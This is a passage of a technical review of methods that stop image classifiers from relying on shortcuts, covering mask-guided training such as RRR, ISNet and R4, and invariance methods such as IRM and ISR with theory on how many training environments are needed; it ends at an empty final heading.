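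*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the prediction error, as in pooled training. Here *y*ₙₖ is 1 if image *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class.

The second term contains the mask *A*, whose entry *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked pixel *j* of image *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the gradient by the mask leaves only the gradients at irrelevant pixels, and squaring them penalizes both positive and negative influence. If the quantity being differentiated were a weighted sum of the pixels, this term would penalize the squared weights on the irrelevant ones.

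The third term is weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters θ small and its output smooth. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

The loss penalizes large gradients at irrelevant pixels but does not encourage them at relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because a confident model should have small gradients even at relevant pixels, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, since annotators make mistakes. If an image has no mask, its row of *A* is all zeros and it contributes nothing to the second term, so a developer can annotate only part of the dataset.

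The number of annotations needed depends on the task and on how training uses them. In a toy dataset of tiny coloured images, a network could predict the class perfectly by checking either whether the four corner pixels had the same colour or whether three pixels at the top all had different colours. Without annotations, networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made them learn the other rule, but took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch included annotated images, 50 were enough.

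λ₁ is hard to choose for the same reason as IRM's penalty weight, because a model that uses the shortcut scores better on validation images that also contain it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are similar in size, which requires no data from the test distribution. In their experiments, this setting also gave the highest test accuracy, and accuracy changed little when λ₁ was off by a factor of ten. With a much larger λ₁, the model failed to learn from the labels and did no better than guessing.

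### Tracing relevance through a deep network

The networks in these experiments had two hidden layers. Input gradients are much noisier in the deep networks used on photographs, so Bassi and colleagues replaced the gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They call the resulting classifier ISNet, for implicit segmentation neural network.

LRP starts from the score that the network gives to a class, before converting the scores to probabilities. It treats this score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If the inputs *a*ⱼ enter neuron *k* with weights *w*ⱼₖ and add up to *z*ₖ, the rule is:

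*R*ⱼ = Σₖ [ *w*ⱼₖ*a*ⱼ / (*z*ₖ + ε · sign(*z*ₖ)) ] · *R*ₖ

If a neuron with relevance 10 received contributions of 2 from the lungs and 3 from a printed letter, it passes back about 4 to the lungs and 6 to the letter. The small constant ε prevents division by zero and absorbs some relevance at weakly active neurons, which makes the final map less noisy. Pixels with negative relevance are evidence against the class.

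During training, ISNet computes such a map for each image and penalizes the background as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every pixel's relevance, so that evidence for and against a class counts equally.
2. Divide the map by the average relevance inside the object's outline. The network then cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking relevance everywhere.
3. Set the relevance inside the outline to zero and combine the rest into a single score *r*. This step gives extra weight to the highest values, because a plain average would dilute a small but influential mark.
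4. Add a penalty of ln(1 + *r*), with the usual setting of the constants.

Another term keeps the total relevance of the object within a normal range, which prevents the maps from vanishing or exploding. The full loss is (1 − *P*) times the classification error plus *P* times the penalty on the maps, where *P* lies between 0 and 1.

ISNet needs a map for every class, including the classes that the network rejects. If the loss covered only the map for tuberculosis, the network could use a background mark that accompanies tuberculosis to lower the score for "healthy", with the same effect on the decision. Because every class needs a map, training time grows with the number of classes. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, remove this dependence with three variants that need only one or two maps per image. One variant computes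 a single map for a quantity that combines the scores of all the classes, so the map shows background influence on any of them.

A developer could also erase the background and train an ordinary classifier on what is left, but a second network must then erase the background of every new image. When Bassi and colleagues removed this second network from a COVID-19 detector, the detector's average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) fell from 0.645 to 0.217. ISNet uses masks and relevance maps only in training, so afterwards it runs as fast as an ordinary classifier of the same design.

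### Keeping, removing and reversing the shortcut

Bassi and colleagues tested ISNet on their dog photographs and on chest X-rays, both with added shapes. The table gives average F1 scores for test images with the same shortcut as in training, no shortcut, or a shortcut that points to the wrong class. "RRR" is the gradient penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*. GAIN instead penalizes the background in Grad-CAM maps, which are coarser attribution maps.

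| Method | Dogs: kept | Dogs: removed | Dogs: reversed | X-rays: kept | X-rays: removed | X-rays: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| GAIN | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| RRR | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| Erase background, then classify | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
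| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

Only ISNet and the method that erases the background scored the same in all three conditions. ISNet scored about 0.55 on the dogs, close to the 0.556 of a standard classifier trained without any added shapes. The difference between 0.556 and 0.926 came from the shortcut. RRR reduced the model's reliance on the shapes but did not eliminate it. On a third task, recognizing facial attributes, ISNet scored 0.807 in every condition, while RRR fell from 0.794 to 0.557.

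The depth of the network seems to explain part of the difference between RRR and ISNet. Bassi and colleagues tried ISNet with a simpler attribution map, the gradient multiplied by the input, which corresponds to LRP with ε set to zero. This version matched the LRP version on the dog images, where the network had 19 layers. On the X-rays, where the network had 121 layers, this version scored 0.542 with the shortcut kept and 0.417 with the shortcut reversed.

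Added shapes are an easy test, since they never overlap the object. The tests on X-rays without artificial shortcuts are closer to real use. In the COVID-19 test, the training classes came from different sources, and the test images came from other hospitals and cities. ISNet had an average F1 score of 0.773, compared with 0.645 for erasing the background, 0.550 for RRR and 0.546 for the standard classifier.

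In the tuberculosis task, the standard classifier scored above 0.985 on held-out images from its training sources but 0.566 on an external collection, little better than chance for two classes. ISNet scored 0.974 and 0.738. Its external score was the best of all the methods, but still about a quarter lower than its score on the training sources. The mask removed the background as a source of error, and the remaining error may come from differences between sources that also affect the lungs, such as exposure, or from differences between the patients.

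### Why the gradient at one image is a weak signal

The gradient only describes how a model responds to very small changes to one image. In Decoy MNIST, the ten training shades are 25 grey levels apart. A network's output could depend on the shade but stay flat around each training shade and change steeply halfway between them. The gradient at the square would then be zero at every training image, so RRR would impose no penalty even though the square completely determines the prediction.

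Weight decay makes such staircases less likely because it smooths the whole network. But it smooths the response to core features too, which makes them harder to learn. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, instead penalize the largest gradient in a region around each image. Their method, R4 (for "robustly right for the right reasons"), minimizes:

prediction error + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖*m* ⊙ ∇*f*(*x* + *m* ⊙ ξ)‖

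The mask *m* is 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 at relevant ones, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The perturbation ξ changes only the irrelevant pixels, by at most ε, and the penalty applies at the steepest point that such a change can reach. In the staircase example, searching shades up to 13 levels away would find the steep parts. If the gradient at the irrelevant pixels stays below δ throughout the region, changing those pixels by up to ε can change the output by at most δε, a guarantee that RRR does not offer.

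Finding the exact maximum is computationally infeasible for complex networks, so Ghitu and colleagues use three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step, as attacks on neural networks do. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values, which gives an upper limit on the gradient. This limit is always somewhat too high, and in large networks it can become too loose to be useful.

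The table shows worst-group accuracy on four image tasks. In the decoy tasks, the shortcut is an added patch. In the skin-lesion photographs, it is a coloured patch that appears in about half of the benign cases, and in the plant images, it is the material around the leaf. The third row shows a combination from earlier work that limits how much the output, rather than the gradient, can change when the irrelevant pixels change.

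| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy skin images | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| RRR | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Output limits plus RRR | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Every version of R4 beat RRR on all four tasks, and Cert-R4 also beat the earlier combination on all of them. Some of the margins are uncertain because accuracy varied between training runs. On the plants, the standard deviation was 21 points for RRR and 29 for Rand-R4, but 1 for Cert-R4. Cert-R4 depends on a suitable architecture. Its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers, and they report no results for it on the largest networks. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs,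 Adv-R4 matched the 99.1% accuracy of pooled training and raised a measure of sensitivity to the object relative to its surroundings from 48.5 to 68.5.

#### Fewer masks and worse masks

Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 can suppress shortcuts with masks on only 20% of the training examples. On Decoy MNIST, Cert-R4 kept its worst-group accuracy until they had removed all the masks, while RRR deteriorated quickly. The network applies the same parameters to every image, so a penalty on some images can discourage a rule for all of them. In the more realistic skin-lesion data, only the benign images with a patch had masks, and these were fewer than half of the total.

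Weight decay complicates the comparison with RRR. In this experiment the researchers reduced it in proportion to the share of images with masks. When they kept it fixed, the accuracy of RRR and the other methods that used weight decay barely changed with the number of masks. They suspect that much of what earlier methods achieved came from weight decay rather than the masks. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, so its result is easier to interpret.

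Errors in the masks mattered more than the number of masks. Shrinking the region marked as irrelevant did little harm to R4. Enlarging it did the most harm, because the mask then covered part of the core feature. Shifting it also lowered accuracy. In a method like ISNet, the annotator outlines the object instead, so the corresponding mistake is drawing the outline too tightly. Ghitu and colleagues advise practitioners to prioritize the quality of masks over their quantity.

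### Masks made by machine

Few datasets come with an outline of every object, but a segmentation model can often supply one. Bassi and colleagues had only rectangular boxes around the dogs, which they turned into outlines with a general-purpose segmentation model. For the COVID-19 X-rays, a network from an earlier study outlined the lungs. So nobody had to outline lungs by hand in that training set to get the external result of 0.773, although people had to provide training data for the segmentation network.

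*CAMAL* (2026), which trains a network's attention to follow segmentation masks, argues that newer models such as Meta's SAM 3 make good masks much easier to produce, because a short prompt is enough to specify what to outline. But a segmentation model can outline the pasture as well as the cow, so someone still has to decide that the label refers to the cow.

*From Attribution to Action* (2025) tries to leave this decision to the training procedure too. Masks from an earlier version of SAM improved results over training without mask guidance, and masks that a component of the model learned for the task improved them further. However, a mask learned from the labels does not provide the same independent information as one from a person. If grass predicts "cow" in all the training images, training can teach the component to mark the grass.

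Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, still have a person decide what is relevant, but apply each decision to many images. They study robots controlled by large pretrained models, which need further training on demonstrations of each new task. During that training, a model can learn to rely on other objects that were on the table. To make masks, a person clicks on the relevant objects in the first frame of a video, and software built on SAM 2 extends the annotation to the remaining frames. The researchers used many such videos to train a small network that predicts a mask from a camera image and a verbal instruction.

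That network then annotates the demonstrations for the new task. An extra loss term measures the difference between the mask and the robot model's attention (the weight it gives each part of the image). The gradient of this term often conflicted with the gradient for learning the right movements. In one run, they conflicted in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, and training became unstable without a correction that removed the conflicting part. The finished robot model runs without masks.

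In simulation, the researchers scattered unrelated objects on the table at test time. Averaged over eight tasks, the model π0.5 succeeded 41% of the time with ordinary training and 71% with masks. In the original scenes, masks raised its success rate only from 83% to 88%. On a real robot, across five tasks with new distracting objects, about 40 of 150 attempts succeeded with ordinary training and about 80 with masks. These results measure what the robot does, so they are stronger evidence than the much greater overlap between the model's attention and human annotations, which the extra loss rewarded directly. Sun and colleagues expect the mask predictor to fail when relevance is ambiguous, when other objects hide the relevant ones, or when a scene differs too much from its training videos.

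### Maps that look right

Mask-based training depends on the attribution map describing the model faithfully. If it does not, a network can learn to produce a better map while still using the shortcut. This happened with GAIN, whose score on the dogs fell from 0.935 to 0.100 when the shapes pointed to the wrong breed. Bassi and colleagues explain that training on Grad-CAM maps can produce maps that show no sign of the background even though it still influences the decision.

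Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the premise systematically. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random at test time. They compared methods that use the mask to penalize the attribution map with methods that use it to alter the training images.

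Penalizing the attribution map increased the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The most successful method gave the network additional training images showing only the clothing. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the maps less. Dembinsky and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it.

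The researchers chose the strength of each penalty by the model's accuracy on the test with random shortcuts, so a poor choice of strength does not explain the small gains. But they trained with the plain input gradient, whose weakness led others to develop ISNet and R4. The study is therefore good evidence against judging a model by its maps and against relying on simple gradient penalties, but it does not test LRP or the gradient over a region. Those methods should be judged by how predictions change when the shortcut changes, and ISNet did well by that standard in the experiments with added shapes.

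### Shortcuts on the object itself

A mask marks a region of the image, so it cannot separate a shortcut from a core feature in the same region. In Colored MNIST the colour is on the digit, so even a perfect outline of the digit includes all of the shortcut. IRM can still train a model to ignore the colour. The colour cast in the experiments of Dembinsky and colleagues poses a similar problem for masks, because removing the background leaves the tint on the clothing. The method that had worked best for squares and backgrounds gave smaller and less consistent gains for the colour cast.

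Advocates can reply that someone who knows the colour is irrelevant can use that knowledge in other ways, such as by converting the images to grey. Dembinsky and colleagues also point to work on detecting cracks in materials, where the training target was a map of the physical stress around the crack's tip rather than a simple outline. Such a target contains more information than a mask, but few tasks have a physical theory from which to derive one.

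A mask also cannot correct a model that uses a relevant feature in the wrong way. Ross and colleagues mention a hospital model that learned to associate asthma with lower risk in pneumonia patients, because those with asthma had received better care. Marking asthma as irrelevant would remove the error, but it would also remove a real warning sign. Ross and colleagues suggest that annotators could in future also mark whether a feature should raise or lower the prediction.

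### Shortcuts that nobody has located

A mask can exclude an unknown shortcut if the annotator marks the relevant pixels instead of the shortcut. The masks for Decoy MNIST covered the grey squares, so someone had to know about them. The masks for ISNet outline the lungs and exclude everything else, including marks that nobody has noticed. The annotator needs to know only where the evidence is. This is often easier, but not always possible, for instance when researchers are looking for an unknown sign of disease.

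When no annotations are available, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models. After each round, the procedure marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trains a new model that must rely on something else. An expert then examines the models and chooses one, because they may all be accurate on the training distribution. On Decoy MNIST, the second model was as accurate as a network trained without decoys.

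*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) looks for regions associated with a shortcut across a population of images, then reduces their influence at test time. The correction improved performance considerably on photographs of faces but only modestly on chest X-rays. One likely reason is that the sign of disease, fluid around the lungs, varies in position, so a single map of shortcut regions for the population fits individual patients poorly.

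*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses no human masks. Its method searches for a small set of regions whose removal would change the prediction, for example from "goose" to "coot", covers them with blurred or averaged pixels, and adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. With one pretrained model, this raised accuracy by 5.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 18.0% on ImageNet-R, which has a different distribution. The method makes a model use more of the available evidence, but it cannot distinguish a core feature from a shortcut. Covering the water behind a goose pushes the model to rely on the bird, but if the method covers the bird's head instead, the model may come to rely on the water.

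The same thing can happen with human masks when an image contains several shortcuts. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that a model may compensate for the loss of one shortcut by relying more on another. They attribute this mainly to how people identify irrelevant features and make the masks, and argue that better masks should prevent it. Their argument is reasonable for shortcuts outside the object, since one accurate outline excludes them all. But the outline doesn't exclude shortcuts inside the object, so a model that can no longer use the pasture may rely more on the colour of a cow's coat.

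## How many environments are needed, and how different they must be

Two training environments were enough for IRM to reject colour in Colored MNIST, but colour is the only shortcut in that dataset. A photograph of a cow can contain many shortcuts, such as the colour of the ground, the brightness of the sky and the height of the horizon. Theorists have asked how the number of environments a method needs grows with the number of shortcuts. Most of their answers are for linear models with unlimited data from each environment. These models are far simpler than an image classifier, but they allow exact counts of the environments needed.

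### Linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for the linear version of IRM. The label depends on the core features through a fixed linear rule plus noise, and the input is a linear mixture of core features and shortcuts. Let *d* be the number of input dimensions and *r* the rank of the representation Φ, which is the number of independent features it keeps. If one predictor on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment, the theorem says that it is invariant in all possible environments too, provided that the training environments lie in "linear general position". This requires more than

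*d* − *r* + *d*/*r*

environments. It also requires a degree of variety. For every nonzero vector *x*, the vectors E[*X*ₑᵀ*X*ₑ]*x* − E[*X*ₑᵀεₑ], one for each environment, must span more than *d* − *r* dimensions (ε is the noise in the label). With five core features, ten shortcuts and a representation of rank five, the formula gives 15 − 5 + 3 = 13, so the theorem needs 14 environments.

The number of environments needed comes from comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. A linear predictor with coefficients *v* passes IRM's test in environment *e* only if *v* · ∇*R*ₑ(*v*) = 0. With squared error, this is one quadratic equation in the *d* coefficients, so each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of predictors that pass. Two random halves of a dataset give the same equation, so together they remove only one degree of freedom.

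Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often sufficient in their experiments. They suggest that in such problems only the causal features can have the same relation to the label in two different environments. In one test they used ten causes of the label, ten effects of it and three training environments, although the formula requires more than 12. IRM still estimated the coefficients more accurately than pooled training or ICP in all eight versions of the test. A single noise level changed the reliability of all ten effects, which may be why three environments were enough. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a version of the condition for non-linear representations.

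### One more environment than shortcuts

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold for a simple classification model. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the features follow normal distributions:

core features: mean *y*μ, variance σ², the same in every environment
shortcuts: mean *y*μₑ, variance σₑ², different in each environment

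The model receives only a mixture of the two. If the mixture is linear and the environments outnumber the shortcut dimensions, every useful linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the shortcuts, apart from degenerate cases. If the environments do not outnumber the shortcut dimensions and the environment means μₑ are linearly independent, some representation uses shortcuts, satisfies the constraint and has a lower error than the best predictor based on core features. IRM minimizes error under this constraint, so it favors that representation. With ten shortcut dimensions, IRM therefore needs at least eleven environments. With only four, the representation can keep seven independent combinations of shortcuts.

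This is because each shortcut can vary while some combination of them stays constant. Suppose cows are labeled +1 and camels −1. The two shortcuts are the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with a variance of 1. The table gives the average of each shortcut for cows, and the averages for camels have the opposite sign.

| | Greenness | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
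| Country 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Country 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Greenness and brightness each relate to the label differently in the first two countries. The best classifier based on their sum is the same in both, so IRM treats the sum as an invariant feature. Adding the third country shows that the sum's relation to the label is not stable either, and no other combination of the two shortcuts is stable across all three countries.

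A combination like this can even classify more accurately than the core features. The sum misclassifies only about 0.2% of animals in the first two countries. If the best classifier based on shape had an error of 2%, IRM would have a feasible solution that ignored shape and did better in both countries. In a country where cows averaged −3 on each shortcut, that solution would be wrong about nearly every animal. Rosenfeld and colleagues derive similar results for V-REx and other variants of IRM. V-REx has the same problem in this example because the classifier based on the sum also has equal risks in the first two countries.

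For the earlier example of five core features and ten shortcuts, the new theorem lowers the requirement from 14 environments to 11. It also shows that IRM fails with ten, whereas the older theorem doesn't cover cases with fewer than 14. IRM's success on Colored MNIST is consistent with the new theorem, which requires two environments for one shortcut.

### Far from the training environments

The threshold holds only for linear mixtures. In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant during training but is not. They draw a ball around the average shortcut values of each class in each training environment, making the balls large enough to contain almost all the training examples. The predictor uses only core features inside the balls, but outside them it also uses the shortcuts, as a predictor trained on pooled data would. For cows and camels, such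 a predictor would use only the animal's shape when the landscape resembled those in the training photographs, and would use both shape and landscape otherwise.

The difference barely affects IRM's gradient penalty because so few training examples fall outside the balls. With 100 shortcut dimensions of variance 1, balls of radius 14 leave out fewer than four examples in a million. If a new environment's average is at least 44 units from every training average and its mirror image, the theorem implies that, with two training environments, the predictor matches pooled training on all but about one in 10,000 of the new examples. If the shortcuts' correlations with the label also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

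More environments help here only if they nearly cover the range of possible ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that pooled training would then do just as well, so IRM has no advantage in either case. The theorem proves that some bad predictor scores almost perfectly on IRM's objective, but not that training a network would find it. A network might have trouble learning such an abrupt switch from core features to shortcuts. Still, IRM was meant to ensure invariance beyond the training environments, and passing its test in training does not guarantee that.

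### Getting more from each environment

The threshold of eleven applies to IRM and its close relatives. Other methods need fewer environments because they use more of the information in each one. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, use covariances, which describe how features vary together within a class. A covariance matrix contains many numbers, so each environment contributes many equations instead of one. Their algorithm has four steps:

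1. Divide the environments into small separate groups.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances within each class are the same in every environment, and discard the rest.
3. Repeat with the next group, starting from the combinations that survived.
4. Stop when as many combinations remain as there are core features, and train an ordinary linear classifier on them.

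A combination of shortcuts that matches by coincidence in one group is unlikely to match again in a new one. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining shortcut dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts. Going from 32 shortcuts to 1,024 adds about five rounds. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so it can't give the exact number of environments needed for ten shortcuts.

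In return, Chen and colleagues assume that the covariances of the shortcuts contain a random part, drawn independently for each environment. This randomness makes repeated coincidences unlikely, but the assumption would fail if photographers in two countries used the same cameras at the same hours. They also assume a linear mixture, unlimited data and a known number of core features. They prove that even under these assumptions, pooled training and IRM can fail when there are no more environments than shortcut dimensions.

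In a simulation with three core features, 32 shortcuts and between 3 and 15 environments, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. For images of digits, Chen and colleagues modified CORAL, an existing method that matches the means and covariances of features. They did not use their full algorithm because its matching stage ignores the labels and would not have found features that predict them. Matching at several layers of the network worked better than matching at the last layer alone.

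*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) uses averages more directly. Its first method, ISR-Mean, computes the average input for one class in each environment. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the core features contribute the same amount to each of these averages, so any difference between the averages must come from shortcuts. ISR-Mean removes the directions in which the averages differ and trains a classifier on what is left. Eleven environments give ten independent differences, enough to remove ten shortcut dimensions.

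With more classes, each environment gives more averages. Five classes in three environments give 5 × 2 = 10 differences, so the multi-class version needs three environments to remove ten shortcut dimensions. In general, *k* classes and *s* shortcut dimensions need *s*/*k* environments, rounded up, plus one. In the two-class model above, the second class adds no new differences because its averages mirror those of the first.

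A third version, ISR-Cov, needs two environments however many shortcuts there are. It takes the covariance matrix of one class in each environment and subtracts one from the other. The core features' contribution cancels, and the remainder shows all the shortcut directions at once. This works only if the shortcuts' variance differs between the two environments.

The table compares the requirements for five core features and ten shortcuts.

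| Method or theorem | Environments needed | Main assumption, besides a linear mixture and unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, by linear general position | 14 | Environments vary in enough directions, and the representation has rank five |
| IRM, by the later threshold | 11 | Averages and variances of the shortcuts are not degenerate |
| ISR-Mean | 11 | Averages of the shortcuts differ in ten independent directions |
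| ISR, five classes | 3 | The ten differences between averages are independent |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | The variance of the shortcuts differs between environments |
| Iterative feature matching | Grows logarithmically | Covariances of the shortcuts are partly random |

Iterative feature matching and the ISR methods also assume that the core features have the same distribution within each class in every environment. If the second country has a different breed of cow, the average shape of a cow changes too, and ISR-Mean would discard part of the shape along with the terrain. IRM's principle requires only that a given shape predict the same label in both countries.

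Wang and colleagues confirmed the counts on synthetic data with five core features and five shortcuts. Where the variances differed, ISR-Cov matched the ideal predictor with two environments, and ISR-Mean matched it consistently with six or more. They also applied the methods to the features of trained networks. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.9% with pooled training to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. On the celebrity photographs, it rose from 46.4% to 55.4% with ISR-Mean and 79.7% with ISR-Cov. The methods barely changed the accuracy of networks trained with Group DRO, which was already 90.8% on Waterbirds.

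These gains are large for only two environments, but the two were unusually well suited to the method. Wang and colleagues defined them by the shortcut itself, which a developer would first have to suspect. One environment had land backgrounds and the other had water, so the difference between the two averages for waterbirds lies almost exactly along the direction that represents the background.

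### From number to difference

With unlimited data, the difference between environments can be tiny, as long as some pair differs in the right respect. Two countries where 80% and 80.001% of cows stand on grass count as different environments, just as two countries with opposite terrains do. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition for linear regression on variables that the analyst observes directly, with no mixing. For every set of variables containing a shortcut, the best coefficients must differ between at least two environments. Two environments can be enough to meet this condition, however many shortcuts there are.

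Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, reach conditions of the same kind for a Bayesian method. For example, the method can rule out a set that adds shortcuts to the true predictors if the sum of α²/σ² over those shortcuts differs between any two environments, where α is the strength of a shortcut's dependence on the label and σ² is its noise.

With a limited number of examples, the size of the difference matters as well. Zhou and colleagues measure it with a separation parameter, γ. For shortcut *j* and core features with the value *x*, let Δⱼ(*x*) be the gap between the highest and the lowest expected value of the shortcut across environments. Then

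γ = √E[maxⱼ Δⱼ(*x*)²]

so γ is a typical size of the largest gap. In the model they study most closely, each shortcut equals the label times a coefficient, plus noise, and only the coefficients change between environments. There γ is simply the largest range of any coefficient. A single shortcut with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.9 in two environments has γ = 0.1.

If no coefficient changes, γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the core features. But a positive γ is not enough, because it reflects only the shortcut that varies most. If one of ten coefficients ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other nine are constant, γ is 0.8 and nine shortcuts remain hidden. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a rank condition. The core features are identifiable, apart from exceptional cases, if the differences between the environments' coefficient vectors span every shortcut dimension. Since *m* environments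 give at most *m* − 1 independent differences, meeting this condition with ten shortcut dimensions again takes at least eleven environments. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer environments may be enough if the shortcuts have a simpler structure.

#### The price of a small difference

Under stronger assumptions, including that every shortcut direction varies by an amount comparable to γ, Zhou and colleagues find a critical number of examples per environment:

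*n*\* ∝ *k*(*d* − *k*) / (*m*γ²)

Here *d* is the total number of feature dimensions, *k* the number of core ones, *m* the number of environments and *n* the number of examples per environment. No method can reliably recover the core features when *n* is less than half of *n*\*, but some method can when *n* is more than twice *n*\*. That method's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/(*nm*γ²).

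The factor 1/γ² arises for the same reason that halving a coin's bias quadruples the number of tosses needed to detect it. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 divides the number of examples needed by 36. The number of environments, *m*, has a weaker effect. Once the environments cover all the shortcut directions, doubling *m* halves the number of examples needed from each one but leaves the total unchanged.

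Computing γ directly on real data requires knowing which features are core. Zhou and colleagues propose an estimate, γ̂, which needs only environment labels and class labels. For each feature, they take the difference between its highest and lowest correlation with the label across environments, and γ̂ is the median of these differences. In the archive of cows and camels, if the codes record the animal and both codes are equally common, the terrain's correlation with the code is 0.6 in one country and 0.8 in the other, and the animal's is 0.5 in both. The differences are 0.2 and 0, so γ̂ is 0.1.

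For images, the features are the activations in the last hidden layer of a network trained on the pooled data. Taking the median makes γ̂ insensitive to a few noisy features, but it can also hide a shortcut. If a tenth of the features encode the terrain and the rest are stable, γ̂ will be close to zero however much the terrain varies.

### What the experiments show

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of γ on synthetic data, normally with four environments and 20 features, four of them core. They measured accuracy as the share of a method's four selected features that were core. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 0.20 to 1.0. At γ = 0.1, the method did no better than choosing four features at random, which would also score 0.20 on average. Increasing the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy from 0.70 to 1.0, and increasing the signal-to-noise ratio from 1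 to 10 raised it from 0.75 to 0.93. These gains are not directly comparable because each test started from a different baseline.

The rank condition can require more environments than necessary. For 16 shortcut dimensions it requires 17, but the method achieved its perfect score with four. In this test, each feature was either entirely core or entirely a shortcut, so the method could evaluate features one at a time instead of considering every mixture of them.

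The next table gives worst-group accuracy on three image datasets. Zhou and colleagues computed γ̂ from networks with pooled training.

| Dataset and setting | γ̂ | Pooled training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, low diversity | 0.12 | 54% | 61% | not reported |
| Colored MNIST, high diversity | 0.45 | 76% | 84% | not reported |
| Celebrity photographs, low diversity | 0.18 | 76% | 82% | 85% |
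| Celebrity photographs, high diversity | 0.38 | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds, low diversity | 0.22 | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds, high diversity | 0.42 | 84% | 86% | 87% |

Accuracy is higher with high diversity in every case, but this supports the theory less than it appears to. On the celebrity photographs and Waterbirds, "low diversity" means all the environments shared a shortcut of strength 0.9, and "high diversity" means the shared strength was zero. The change therefore weakened the shortcut itself, which helps any method. Pooled training, which does not use environment labels, gained 13 and 16 points, while IRM gained 8 and 12. If diversity were the main cause, IRM should have gained more than pooled training.

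Colored MNIST is a cleaner test because Zhou and colleagues varied how much the relation between colour and label differed across environments. But pooled training improved there too, by 22 points compared with 23 for IRM. When two environments of equal size differ by 0.8 in how often colour disagrees with the label, colour agrees with the label between 40% and 60% of the time in the merged data, so even a method that ignores the environments gains little from using colour.

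The low-diversity version of Colored MNIST (γ = 0) has identical environments, so in theory the environment labels contain no information about which feature is core. IRM still outperformed pooled training, with 61% versus 54% accuracy on the worst group and 83.5% versus 82.0% OOD accuracy. The worst-group lead is about three times the variation between training runs. Perhaps the gradient penalty also works as ordinary regularization, like the weight penalties and early stopping that made Group DRO effective, but Zhou and colleagues do not test this. A lead for IRM over pooled training therefore does not prove that the environments were informative.

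### Identifiable but hard to find

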